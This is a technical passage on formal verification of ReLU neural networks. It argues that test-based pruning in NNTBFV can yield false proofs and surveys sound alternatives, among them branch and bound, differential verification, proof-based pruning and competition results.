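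*Fairify* (2022), a paper on fairness verification, uses this kind of reasoning to remove neurons safely. Its procedure first computes a lower and an upper bound for each pre-activation and marks a neuron for removal if the upper bound is negative. For each remaining candidate, it uses a solver to check whether the neuron must be inactive, given only the bounds on the preceding layer. These queries contain no ReLUs, so they are much easier than verifying the whole network.

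NNTBFV would save the most time on neurons that simple bounds cannot show to be active or inactive, since these may force the verifier to split into cases. The evidence is also weakest for these neurons, because the only reason to think they are inactive is that no test activated them.

The tests could still help find neurons that are safe to remove. Once a test has activated a neuron, there is no need to check whether that neuron is always inactive. Based on the thesis's figures, NNTBFV's tests would rule out 272 of 300 neurons, leaving only 28 for a verifier to examine. Haiyi Liu points out that tests are easy to run in parallel and that verification-based pruning can time out. Both are good reasons to run the tests first, even if a verifier makes the final decision.

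Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, ran several verifiers to measure how much pruning helped verification on networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Without pruning, complete verifiers usually could not handle fully connected networks with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections within ten minutes of processor time. The pruning is part of training, so a proof about the pruned network applies to the network that users would deploy.

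A comparable experiment for NNTBFV would run the same verifier on the original and pruned networks, include the time spent searching for tests in the total, and check whether the verdicts agree. No one seems to have published such an experiment or independently replicated the existing results.

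## Does a proof about the pruned network hold for the original?

NNTBFV gives the verifier a pruned network, but the engineer wants to know about the original. A proof about the pruned network also holds for the original if every removed neuron is inactive on every input that satisfies the precondition. NNTBFV never checks this condition, so it can report a false property as proved even with a sound verifier.

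### When the two networks agree

Let N be the original network and N′ the pruned one. Pruning deletes some hidden neurons and their connections and leaves all other weights and biases unchanged. If all the deleted neurons are inactive in N for an input x, then N(x) = N′(x).

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Both networks receive the same input. Suppose the remaining neurons in one layer have the same values in both networks. In N, a remaining neuron j in the next layer has the pre-activation

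zⱼ = bⱼ + Σ wⱼₖvₖ (over remaining neurons k) + Σ wⱼₖvₖ (over deleted neurons k).

The second sum is 0, because an inactive neuron outputs 0. The rest is what N′ computes for neuron j, so j also has the same value in both networks. Repeating this step up to the output layer gives N(x) = N′(x).

Suppose a verifier has now proved that N′ satisfies the postcondition Q on every input that satisfies the precondition P. For the original network, this proves only that

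for every x: if P(x) holds and all deleted neurons are inactive on x, then Q(N(x)) holds.

The extra condition disappears only if P(x) implies it. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since later layers can cancel the effect of an active neuron.)

Tests cannot establish the condition for a whole cell, because each test shows only that the deleted neurons are inactive throughout the linear region containing its input. The proof is therefore guaranteed to hold for N only on the regions that the tests reached, and a few linear programs per test would settle the property there without pruning.

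A counterexample is easier to check on the original network than a proof is. If the verifier finds one for N′, the engineer can run N on the same input and see whether it also fails.

### A false proof

Two neurons are enough to make the method fail. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9)
- y₁ = h₁
- y₂ = h₁ + h₂

with the postcondition y₂ ≤ y₁. The neuron h₂ is active only in a small triangle at the corner (1, 1), which takes up 0.5% of the square. A hundred tests drawn uniformly at random all miss it about 61% of the time.

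If no test activates h₂, NNTBFV removes it. Both outputs of the pruned network then equal h₁, so the verifier correctly proves y₂ ≤ y₁ for that network. But the original network outputs y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 2.1 at (1, 1). Since y₂ − y₁ = h₂ in the original, the neuron that NNTBFV removed causes the fault, and the original violates the postcondition everywhere in the triangle.

Gradient ascent does not prevent this, because Algorithm 1 in Haiyi Liu's thesis discards generated tests that violate the postcondition, and every test that activates h₂ violates it. The pre-activation of h₂ has gradient (1, 1) everywhere, so a search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) with step size 0.1 reaches the counterexample (1, 1) in five steps. The procedure discards this test, removes h₂ and ends with a proof.

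The algorithm records the initial tests without looking at their outputs, so an initial test at (1, 1) would have saved h₂.

If the algorithm reported (1, 1) as a counterexample, it would refute the property without a verifier. The algorithm would still be unsound, because a search from another starting point can leave the square before reaching the triangle.

### A misplaced negation

As printed, NNTBFV's final verification query negates the cell instead of the postcondition. For each cell prpᵢ, formula 3.14 in the thesis asks for a solution of

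¬prpᵢ ∧ constraints(pathᵢ) ∧ PO,

where constraints(pathᵢ) encodes the pruned network and PO is the postcondition. If there is no solution, the thesis counts the cell as proved. The correct query is

prpᵢ ∧ constraints(pathᵢ) ∧ ¬PO.

The printed formula can return inputs that are not counterexamples, and it can also miss real ones. A network that gives an unacceptable output for every input would pass, because none of its outputs satisfy PO.

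The notation of the original TBFV may explain the error, but only half of it. Shaoying Liu wrote a functional scenario as ˜S_pre ∧ Cᵢ ∧ Dᵢ in 2012, using the tilde to mark the values of variables before the program runs. In logic, the same sign often means "not". Reading it that way gives ¬S_pre ∧ Cᵢ ∧ Dᵢ, which has the same form as the formula in the thesis. This explanation is an inference. A functional scenario describes correct behaviour, so a search for counterexamples would still need to negate the postcondition.

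The error probably has little practical effect, because Haiyi Liu states the verification problem correctly elsewhere in the thesis and leaves the encoding to existing verifiers.

### How many ACAS Xu neurons did NNTBFV remove by mistake?

In the ACAS Xu experiment, NNTBFV removed about 15 more neurons per network than the verifier-based method. These extra removals were all mistakes only if every neuron the verifier-based method kept can be active.

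This method, which comes from Lahav and Katz, kept 95.8% of the neurons, including any for which the verifier ran out of time. Haiyi Liu's statement that the kept neurons will definitely activate is therefore too strong, and the figure of 15 is an upper estimate.

Counts from Gokulanathan and colleagues show how much the timeouts matter. They ran 20,000 random tests on each of the 45 networks, which left 1,069 neurons silent, and gave the verifier up to four hours to decide whether each could be active.

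| Result | All 45 networks | Average per network |
|---|---|---|
| Activated by a random test | 12,431 | 276.2 |
| Shown to be active by the verifier | 15 | 0.3 |
| Proved inactive | 535 | 11.9 |
| Undecided after four hours | 519 | 11.5 |

Between 1.4% and 50% of the neurons that stayed silent through 20,000 tests can therefore be active, depending on the undecided cases. In an average network, 277 to 288 neurons can be active. NNTBFV activated 272, so on these figures it removed 5 to 16 by mistake.

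Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the experiments may have covered different inputs. Lahav and Katz found that 4.2% of neurons could be removed over the entire input domain, which leaves 95.8%, the same figure as in the thesis. (The 4.2% includes 0.2% that are always active, which a linear function can replace.) NNTBFV's tests, however, had to satisfy a precondition. Random tests activated 92% of the neurons for Gokulanathan and colleagues but only 81.67% in the thesis, even though the thesis used more tests. A narrower input range in the thesis would explain the difference and would also make more neurons truly inactive. The published figures are therefore compatible with anything from no mistakes to about 16 per network.

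### Removing only neurons that are proved inactive

The most direct fix is to remove a neuron only after proving that it is inactive on the whole cell. For the two-neuron network, cutting each input range at 0.5 gives four cells, and simple interval arithmetic bounds the pre-activation of h₂ on each cell.

| x₁ | x₂ | Upper bound for h₂'s pre-activation | Remove h₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5) | [0, 0.5) | −0.9 | yes |
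| [0, 0.5) | [0.5, 1] | −0.4 | yes |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5) | −0.4 | yes |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | 0.1 | no |

On the first three cells, the two networks agree and the property holds. On the last cell, h₂ stays in the network, so a complete verifier will find a counterexample such as (1, 1).

Interval bounds are quick to compute, but they become looser with every layer, so they identify few inactive neurons deep in a network. A complete verifier can identify more but may take a long time. Gokulanathan and colleagues could remove 4% of the neurons this way, but the 519 queries that timed out alone took more than 2,000 hours of machine time, although separate machines can run queries in parallel.

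Proving neurons inactive is a lot of preparation for a proof that may itself be fast. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled every ACAS Xu instance, each within 116 seconds. Verifiers have improved since the pruning experiment, so proving neurons inactive should now be faster, but so should verifying the original property directly. Proving neurons inactive is more worthwhile if the engineer can reuse the smaller network for many properties, or needs it anyway to save memory.

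The queries also had a small gap because the verifier could not express "greater than 0". Gokulanathan and colleagues instead asked whether a neuron's output could reach 0.01, so a neuron they removed could still output a smaller positive value. They tried several limits on one network and found almost the same neurons to remove each time, which suggests that the gap made little difference there.

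A verifier can also check the removals on the pruned network itself. For this, N′ keeps each deleted neuron as an extra output, computing its pre-activation but not passing the value on. If the verifier proves that none of these extra outputs exceeds 0 for any admissible input, then all deleted neurons are inactive in N as well. In the first hidden layer, the pre-activations are the same in both networks, so the deleted neurons there output 0 in N. The second layer therefore receives the same values in both networks, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

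The verifier can check these conditions together with the postcondition. If an extra output can exceed 0, the engineer puts the corresponding neuron back and runs the check again. In the example, the extra output is x₁ + x₂ − 1.9, and the verifier would find that it reaches 0.1 at (1, 1).

With this addition, NNTBFV would be sound whenever its verifier is. But for an ACAS Xu network, the verifier would have to prove 28 additional conditions to remove 28 ReLUs. Only an experiment could show whether this is faster than verifying the original network.

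### Deploying the pruned networks

Another option is to deploy the sub-networks that the proofs are about, with a dispatcher that sends each input to the sub-network for its cell. TBFV-INN's retraining already requires this.

The proofs then apply directly, even if the sub-networks disagree with the original. In the two-neuron example, deploying the pruned network would remove the fault. But a specification usually describes only part of what a network should do. Property φ₃, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" in certain situations but doesn't specify which way to turn, so a wrongly pruned network could satisfy φ₃ and still turn the wrong way.

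Wrong removals can also make the output jump at the borders between cells. The original network has no such jumps, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, but a dispatcher may switch between two sub-networks whose outputs differ at the border. Suppose a border at x₁ = 0.95 divides the square, and the tests activate h₂ in the right-hand cell but not in the left-hand one. At x₂ = 1, y₂ approaches 1.95 at the border in the left sub-network but is 2.00 in the right one.

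In a collision-avoidance system, a jump could produce different advisories for two almost identical situations. A jump also complicates proofs of local robustness, because if the ball around an example crosses a border, the engineer has to verify each part with its own sub-network and check that both give the same label. These jumps do not occur if a proof justifies every removal, because each sub-network then agrees with the original on its cell.

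The dispatcher also needs a network for inputs outside the precondition. If the original handles them, there can also be jumps at the precondition's outer border. The arrangement also takes more memory. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once replaces one network with 32, although the prototypes were meant to save memory. Lahav and Katz recommend their version of this arrangement for systems with plenty of storage.

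After each round of retraining, the engineer has to verify all the properties for that cell again, including those already proved, and correcting one violation may cause another. Retraining can also create jumps where the pruning itself was exact.

Some of this work may be reusable. *MUC-G4* (2025) stores minimal unsatisfiable cores from a proof about the original network and uses them to guide the verification of a compressed version. Each core is a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, but can be if any one is removed. For pruning, the method assumes that the remaining weights are unchanged, so it does not cover retraining after pruning. It also requires verifying the original network first, which NNTBFV is meant to avoid.

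### Bounding the difference between the networks

Removing a neuron that is sometimes active may be acceptable if the outputs change very little. Differential verification makes this precise by proving, for an input set X and a small number ε, that

for every x in X: |N′(x) − N(x)| < ε.

A property proved for the pruned network also holds for the original if the proof leaves enough margin. If pruning changes each output by less than ε, it changes the difference between two outputs by less than 2ε. To establish y₂ ≤ y₁ for the original, it is therefore enough to prove y₂ ≤ y₁ − 2ε for the pruned network.

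In the two-neuron example, removing h₂ leaves y₁ unchanged and lowers y₂ by at most 0.1. The pruned network has y₂ = y₁ and therefore no margin, so the proof of y₂ ≤ y₁ does not hold for the original. If the specification were y₂ ≤ y₁ + 0.1, the margin would be just large enough, and the original would satisfy the property even though h₂ can be active.

Calculating the range of each network's output separately and subtracting gives a loose bound on their difference, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. On the unit square, y₂ lies between 0 and 2.1 in the original and between 0 and 2 in the pruned network, so subtraction allows a difference anywhere from −2 to 2.1. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron shows that h₁ is identical in both and that the outputs differ only because of h₂, which is at most 0.1.

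*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) turned this comparison into a verification method for two networks with the same structure. At each layer, the method combines the difference from earlier layers with the difference added by that layer's weights. If the final bound on the output difference is too large, the method runs a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the input range and repeats the analysis on each part.

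Paulsen and colleagues first compared a network with an exact copy of itself. ReluDiff proved in less than a second that the outputs agree, while the verifier ReluVal timed out after several hours. They then rounded the weights of several networks from 32 to 16 bits. For ACAS Xu, they tried to prove that the target score changed by less than 0.05, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. ReluDiff succeeded on 123 of 142 problems and ReluVal on 69.

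Rounding changes each weight only slightly, whereas pruning deletes all of a neuron's connections. A pruned network can still have the same structure as the original if the deleted neuron is kept with its incoming weights and bias set to 0. But the difference between the two networks may be much larger than after rounding, and therefore harder to bound tightly.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, tested pruned networks directly, including some that had been trained further. Their tool, VeryDiff, uses zonotopes, which describe each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables between −1 and 1. Several neurons can depend on the same variables, which preserves relationships between neurons that separate intervals lose. VeryDiff calculates one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues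 (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, explain that all three have to share their variables, because otherwise the third would be no tighter than subtracting the first two.

The table shows how many bounds on the output difference VeryDiff and the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved or refuted.

| Networks | Tool | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 |
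| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 |
| Handwritten digits | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 |

VeryDiff proved more bounds in both groups, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples for the digit networks. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN did so because of its adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that violate the property. They warn that larger weight differences can reduce VeryDiff's speed advantage.

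For classifiers, the natural requirement is that both networks choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues found that differential verification does not help prove this. The requirement also usually fails on large input sets, because pruning changes the class of some borderline inputs. They therefore require agreement only where the reference network's confidence is at least δ. For δ = 0.9, the highest score must exceed every other score by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. This margin makes the bound on the difference between the networks' outputs useful.

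They justify relying on the reference network's confidence by assuming that the engineer already trusts this network, which in their setting is the original. For NNTBFV, the proof is about the pruned network and has to carry over to the original, so the pruned network would have to serve as the reference. Nobody has a reason to trust its confidence yet.

Differential verification also has to analyse the original network, which NNTBFV was designed to avoid. VeryDiff processes both networks as well as their difference. Teuber and colleagues note that deciding whether the difference stays below ε is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving a property of a single network. Differential verification can still save time if one bound serves many properties that share a precondition, as φ₁ and φ₂ do. Dividing the precondition into cells makes a saving less likely, because each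 cell has its own pruned network and needs its own bound.

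## How do sound verifiers use tests and partitions?

NNTBFV is unsound because it assumes that a neuron inactive in every test is inactive on the whole cell. Sound verifiers also run tests, but the only thing a test can prove is that the property is false, by finding an input that violates it. Verifiers can also use tests to guess where to divide the input range or which neurons are inactive, but these guesses still need a proof.

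If the cells cover the precondition and a sound verifier proves the postcondition on each of them, the property holds no matter how the engineer or tool chose the cells. A poor choice only makes verification slower.

### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers find their cells by branch and bound. The verifier starts with the whole precondition as its only cell and repeats three steps:

1. Attack the cell, for example by gradient ascent towards a violation. If this finds a counterexample, stop and report it.
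2. Compute bounds on the outputs over the whole cell. If every value within the bounds satisfies the postcondition, the cell is finished.
3. Otherwise, split the cell and add the parts to the list of open cells.

When no open cells remain, the verifier has proved the property.

The small network from the beginning computes y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the postcondition y ≤ 0.9, an attack starts at (0.8, 0.3) and follows the gradient (2, 0). With a step size of 0.1, it reaches (1, 0.3), where y = 1. This point violates the postcondition, so the verifier doesn't need to compute any bounds.

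No attack can succeed against the property y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic over the whole square gives an upper bound of 2 on y, which is too loose to prove the property, so the verifier splits the square at x₂ = 0.5. In the lower half, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5. In the upper half, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1. The upper bound on y is 1.5 in both halves, which completes the proof.

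The tool SobolBox does not use bounds. It samples the inputs, improves the most extreme samples by local optimisation, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound" in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). One benchmark consisted of 100 logical formulas written as networks, 50 of which had counterexamples. SobolBox found 10 of these counterexamples and gave 33 incorrect answers.

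### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

Cutting the inputs into smaller cells does not always work. The small network satisfies the postcondition y ≤ 1, but for any cell that touches the edge x₁ = 1 and has width w in x₂, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + w. This is more than 1 however thin the cell is, so a verifier that relied on these bounds would keep cutting forever.

A verifier can instead split a neuron into two cases, one where its pre-activation is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. Splitting both hidden neurons gives the four cases from the beginning, and the verifier can prove y ≤ 1 in each. A network has a finite number of ReLUs, so splitting always ends. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is affine and linear programming decides the case exactly.

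Splitting a neuron in the first hidden layer also cuts the input space along a slanted line, which precondition partition cannot do. In the demonstration network FN, for example, splitting a neuron that computes ReLU(i₁ − i₂) cuts the input space along the line i₁ = i₂.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because each cut can tighten the bounds on many neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, as a typical case. For an image, narrowing the range of one pixel among thousands changes very little, so neuron splitting is usually better if the bounds leave few neurons undecided. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time. Input splitting also works for smooth activation functions, which have no active and inactive cases.

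### Pruning with a proof for each neuron

In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz aim to replace every neuron that is always inactive or always active. An optimisation solver first computes bounds on each pre-activation, with a limit of 10 seconds per query. They then run 100,000 random tests and rule out replacing any neuron that is active in some tests and inactive in others. A verifier examines the remaining candidates for up to four hours per query.

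For ACAS Xu, they divided each of the five inputs into eight equal parts, which gives 32,768 cells, and ran the full procedure on 50 randomly chosen cells. The table shows the average result per cell, converted to a network of 300 neurons.

| Result | Share | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds prove that the state never changes | 68.5% | about 206 |
| Tests show that both states occur | 26.4% | about 79 |
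| Verifier proves that the state never changes | 1.7% | about 5 |
| No proof that the state never changes | 3.4% | about 10 |

The tests reduced the number of neurons the verifier had to examine from about 94 per cell to 15. All 15 had kept the same state through 100,000 tests, but the verifier proved only five of them fixed. A method that relied on the tests alone would have replaced the other ten as well.

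Lahav and Katz also removed neurons that can change state without ever changing the network's advisory. They used tests to select a set of neurons, then used the verifier to check that removing the whole set was safe. This worked in 75% of the cells. Altogether, they removed 82.5% of the neurons on average, compared with 4.2% when they treated the whole input domain as one cell. (The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 71%, which conflicts with this average.) In some cells no neurons remained, so the network was equivalent to an affine function there. In another, they could remove only 58%.

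The proofs make the pruning safe, but computing the bounds takes two queries per neuron, or almost 20 million queries for all the cells, before the verifier starts. Lahav and Katz mention easier verification only as a side effect.

### Cells from labelled data

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to find regions where a single label should apply, whereas branch and bound divides a precondition that someone has already written. It groups nearby inputs into clusters and keeps dividing any cluster that contains more than one label. It then places a ball around each cluster's centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre. For every other label, the verifier Reluplex checks whether the network ranks it above the cluster's label anywhere in the region.

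For one ACAS Xu network, 2.66 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one point. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each:

- 18 were safe for every label.
- 9 were safe for some labels, and the checks for the others timed out.
- 3 timed out for every label.
- 6 contained counterexamples.

These add up to 36, and the paper does not account for the other four. The networks' developers helped narrow down the counterexamples by requiring a plausible heading and speeds. Valid counterexamples remained in four clusters, and the experts considered them minor borderline cases. A network for handwritten digits did much worse, with counterexamples in all ten clusters checked.

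The proofs cover only part of the input range. Reluplex cannot express a round ball, so for ACAS Xu it checked only the points whose distances from the centre along the five inputs add up to at most the radius. These points make up just 5% of the ball's volume. The balls also leave gaps between them, so even proving all 7,100 clusters safe would not prove a property of the whole input range.

Like a software tester, DeepSafe relies on a uniformity hypothesis, but its hypothesis is that every point in the region has the same *correct* label. The verifier can check whether the network labels the region consistently, but not whether the assumption itself holds for aircraft or digits.

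### Preconditions from activation patterns

Prophecy, like DeepTBFV, derives a precondition from neuron activations, but it uses many inputs instead of one. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the procedure:

1. Run a dataset through the network and record the neurons' values, or just their states, in one layer.
2. Train a decision tree to predict from this record whether the output has the desired property.
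3. Turn the branches of the tree into rules, such as "if one neuron is active and another is inactive, the output is label 1".
4. Choose the rule that the most inputs support and try to prove it with the verifier Marabou.

A rule constrains only some of the neurons in a layer, so the inputs that satisfy it can come from many linear regions. The rule can therefore cover far more inputs than DeepTBFV's precondition, but proving it takes more than a single linear program.

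Marabou first tries to prove the rule within a box around the supporting inputs. If the proof fails, Prophecy fixes the layer's values to those of one supporting input and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the network's inputs too. This last attempt always succeeds because it covers a single input whose output is already known. A successful proof may therefore cover a region around thousands of images or only one test, as in Fukuoka's proof about even numbers, which covered only x = 8.

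In an example with handwritten digits, the tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covers 4,332 training images, about 81% of the relevant ones. It applies to a layer with ten neurons, apparently the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202 and all other scores, except the one for 9, to stay below 1,779, which is close to assuming that the network predicts 5. A rule for the digit 2, based on an earlier layer, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out confusion with six of the nine other digits and timed out on the rest.

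Rules can also divide a long proof into two shorter ones. To prove that A implies B, an engineer can prove that A implies a rule σ, using only the layers up to σ, and then prove that σ implies B. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the method, notes that if Marabou or another verifier can prove B only from a stronger version of σ, the first proof must show that A implies that stronger version.

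### VERAPAK: who checks the partition?

VERAPAK combines partitioning, attacks and a verifier that users can replace. It keeps a queue of undecided regions. If a region contains a known counterexample, VERAPAK splits it to isolate the part that fails. Otherwise it calls the verifier. If the verifier cannot decide, VERAPAK splits the region, runs attacks on the parts and returns them to the queue.

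VERAPAK splits a region by dividing each of its M widest inputs into d equal parts, which gives dᴹ cells. For example, with M = 2 and d = 4, a rectangle measuring 10 by 8 becomes 16 cells of 2.5 by 2. Precondition partition uses the same kind of grid, but VERAPAK refines its grid only where verification requires smaller cells.

If the partitioning code loses a cell, every individual proof can be correct and the overall verdict can still be false. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, addressed this with a proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They modelled the partitioning procedure and proved that:

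- it produces exactly dᴹ cells, all inside the original region
- no two cells overlap except at their boundaries
- the volumes of the cells add up to the volume of the original
- the main loop terminates.

The argument that splitting terminates relies on the finite precision of computer arithmetic, since a region of real numbers can be divided forever. The smallest gap between two 32-bit floating-point numbers is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so an input range of width 1 can be halved at most 149 times. For five inputs, the limit is 745 splits. The Dafny model therefore gives each region a finite number of remaining splits, which decreases with every split.

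This guarantees that the loop ends, but it may take a long time, since 745 rounds of halving could in principle produce 2⁷⁴⁵ cells. It may also end without an answer if the verifier uses up a region's budget before reaching a result.

The proof also assumes that the external verifier never labels an unsafe region safe, that the attacks stay inside the region, and that both finish. An axiom states that the sorting function from the Python library NumPy, which selects the widest inputs, works correctly. The proof covers a Dafny model in which region boundaries are real numbers, whereas VERAPAK itself runs in Python and uses floating-point numbers.

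Davis and colleagues paired the proof with a test generator to check that the Python program agrees with the Dafny model. The generator produces regions that satisfy the Dafny preconditions, runs the program on them and checks the results against the Dafny postconditions. They ran 100,000 such tests and found no violations. This reverses the roles of tests and proofs in TBFV, where a test comes first and a proof generalises it. Here, the proof covers every input to the model, and the tests check for differences between the model and the program.

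The checks allow for rounding, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵, so they could miss a very narrow gap between two cells, and no verifier would examine the inputs in that gap. The study is encouraging evidence for combining test generators with proofs, but it is small, covering one algorithm with about 100 lines of core logic. Davis and colleagues say that the generator exposes mismatches during development, but they don't report how many it found or give benchmark results for VERAPAK as a verifier.

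### What verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN came first among the seven tools ranked in the 2025 competition, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with linear bounds, which a graphics processor (GPU) computes for many cells at once.

The table shows the results of five tools on the 186 ACAS Xu instances. The times include start-up.

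| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Start-up | Typical time to prove φ₁ for one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 6.0 s | about 8 s |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 5.9 s | 18 to 20 s |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 0.9 s | 1 to 3 s |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 6.0 s | 10 to 76 s |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 10.9 s | 12 to 20 s |

For φ₃, α,β-CROWN typically needed less than two seconds after start-up. Reluplex had averaged about eleven minutes per network in 2017, on different hardware.

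The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its instances, proving 17 and finding a counterexample for the other. But it settled only 125 of 200 instances for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The creators of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy instances, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

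Two studies from 2026 address the time and memory that verification takes. Ren and colleagues reduce the number of bounds computed during neuron splitting. Existing tools recompute the bounds after every split, and they often need many splits to prove a case. Because the bounds usually improve with each split, the new method makes several splits at once and then searches for the point where the proof first succeeds. A wrong guess about this point takes extra time but does not affect soundness. On 500 problems, the method cut the average time by 17% to 30%, depending on the network.

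Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the verification of one network over two GPUs. One version divides the calculations and halves peak memory, but its bounds become much looser in deep networks. The other divides only the stored weights. It reduces peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU. For complete verification, however, they found that most of the memory goes to values that the verifier optimises for each neuron, not to the weights.

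### Would test-based pruning still help on ACAS Xu?

Running NNTBFV's search on a GPU would probably offer little advantage over α,β-CROWN, which takes about two seconds after start-up to prove φ₁ for one network. The search ran for 30,000 iterations, so each would have to take less than 0.07 milliseconds to finish in the same time. A GPU could run many iterations in parallel, but this would save at most two seconds compared with α,β-CROWN, and the removals would still need proofs.

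Some instances take longer. nnenum needed 62 seconds for one φ₁ proof that α,β-CROWN finished in about 8 seconds, and NeuralSAT needed 98 seconds for one φ₂ proof that nnenum finished in less than 2. Running two verifiers side by side would therefore be simpler than pruning, and it keeps the guarantee.

Pruning also does little about neurons whose state the bounds cannot determine, which take up most of a verifier's time. The Relusplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to contain more of these neurons while computing the same function. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of its instances and PyRAT solved 35%. Some of the original networks came from ACAS Xu, where both tools had solved nearly every instance, but others were harder to begin with, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

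Pruning during training, by contrast, needs no such proofs. *Verification of Neural Networks* reports that removing neurons helped every verifier in its experiments. Removing individual weights helped only on small networks, and only when it removed a very large share of them, such as 90%.

On ACAS Xu, tests are most useful as attacks. For most networks that violate φ₂, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample within about half a second of starting up.

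### Proofs about real numbers

Most of these proofs treat weights, inputs and sums as real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. An exaggerated example shows what can go wrong. Take an input x between 0.5 and 1 and the network

y = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸.

In real arithmetic y = x, so a sound verifier can prove y ≥ 0.5. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ and the deployed network outputs 0 for every input. A single test on the deployed network would reveal the error, because the test uses the network's actual arithmetic.

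In practice, rounding errors are usually much smaller, but they affected the 2025 competition results. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The table shows how many answers counted as incorrect in the regular track.

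| Tool | Strict | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |

NeuralSAT's increase of 12 and CORA's increase of 18 match the number of proofs each tool reported on a benchmark with a counterexample deliberately hidden in every instance. Both tools received points for these false proofs under strict scoring.

All 19 of NNV's additional errors came from one image benchmark. NNV reported proofs for 190 of its 200 instances and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Rounding may not be the only cause, because NNV can also use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

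A verifier can guard against rounding in its own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say its bounds are sound for floating-point arithmetic. But the deployed network may add its terms in a different order from the verifier, which changes the rounding. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided one network's sums between two GPUs, the bounds changed by about 3 × 10⁻⁸, although the calculation was mathematically the same.

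A safety margin can cover both kinds of error, as it can for pruning. The engineer first needs a reliable limit on how much rounding can change the output on the hardware that will run the network. The property must also leave room for the margin. For the small network, y ≤ 1 leaves no room because the output reaches exactly 1.

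## What changes when the activation function is smooth?

A test of a ReLU network reveals a path because each neuron is either on or off. Smooth activation functions have no such switch. Three common ones are:

- sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1
- tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from −1 to 1
- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most z.

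These functions are curved, so a network that uses them has no linear regions. The linear program that determined whether a property held around a single test therefore no longer applies.

### Activation patterns without a switch

NNTBFV counts a neuron as active if its output exceeds a threshold, usually 0. A sigmoid neuron's output is always above 0, so a single test marks every neuron as active and the method removes nothing.

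With GELU and tanh, the same rule removes neurons that matter. NNTBFV treats a neuron as silent and deletes it if its output is negative in every test. It would therefore delete a GELU neuron whose output stays near the function's minimum of about −0.17, at z ≈ −0.75, even though a weight of 5 turns that output into a change of −0.85 in the next sum. It would even delete a tanh neuron that outputs −0.96 in every test, close to tanh's lower limit of −1. TBFV-INN would keep both neurons because it compares the absolute value of the output with the threshold.

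The leaky ReLU outputs z for a positive pre-activation and γz otherwise, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. It has two linear pieces, so activation patterns and linear regions still exist, and DeepTBFV's calculation works if γ replaces the zeros in the matrices Λᵢ. But pruning an inactive neuron changes the network's output, because the neuron outputs γz instead of zero.

### The error from a higher threshold

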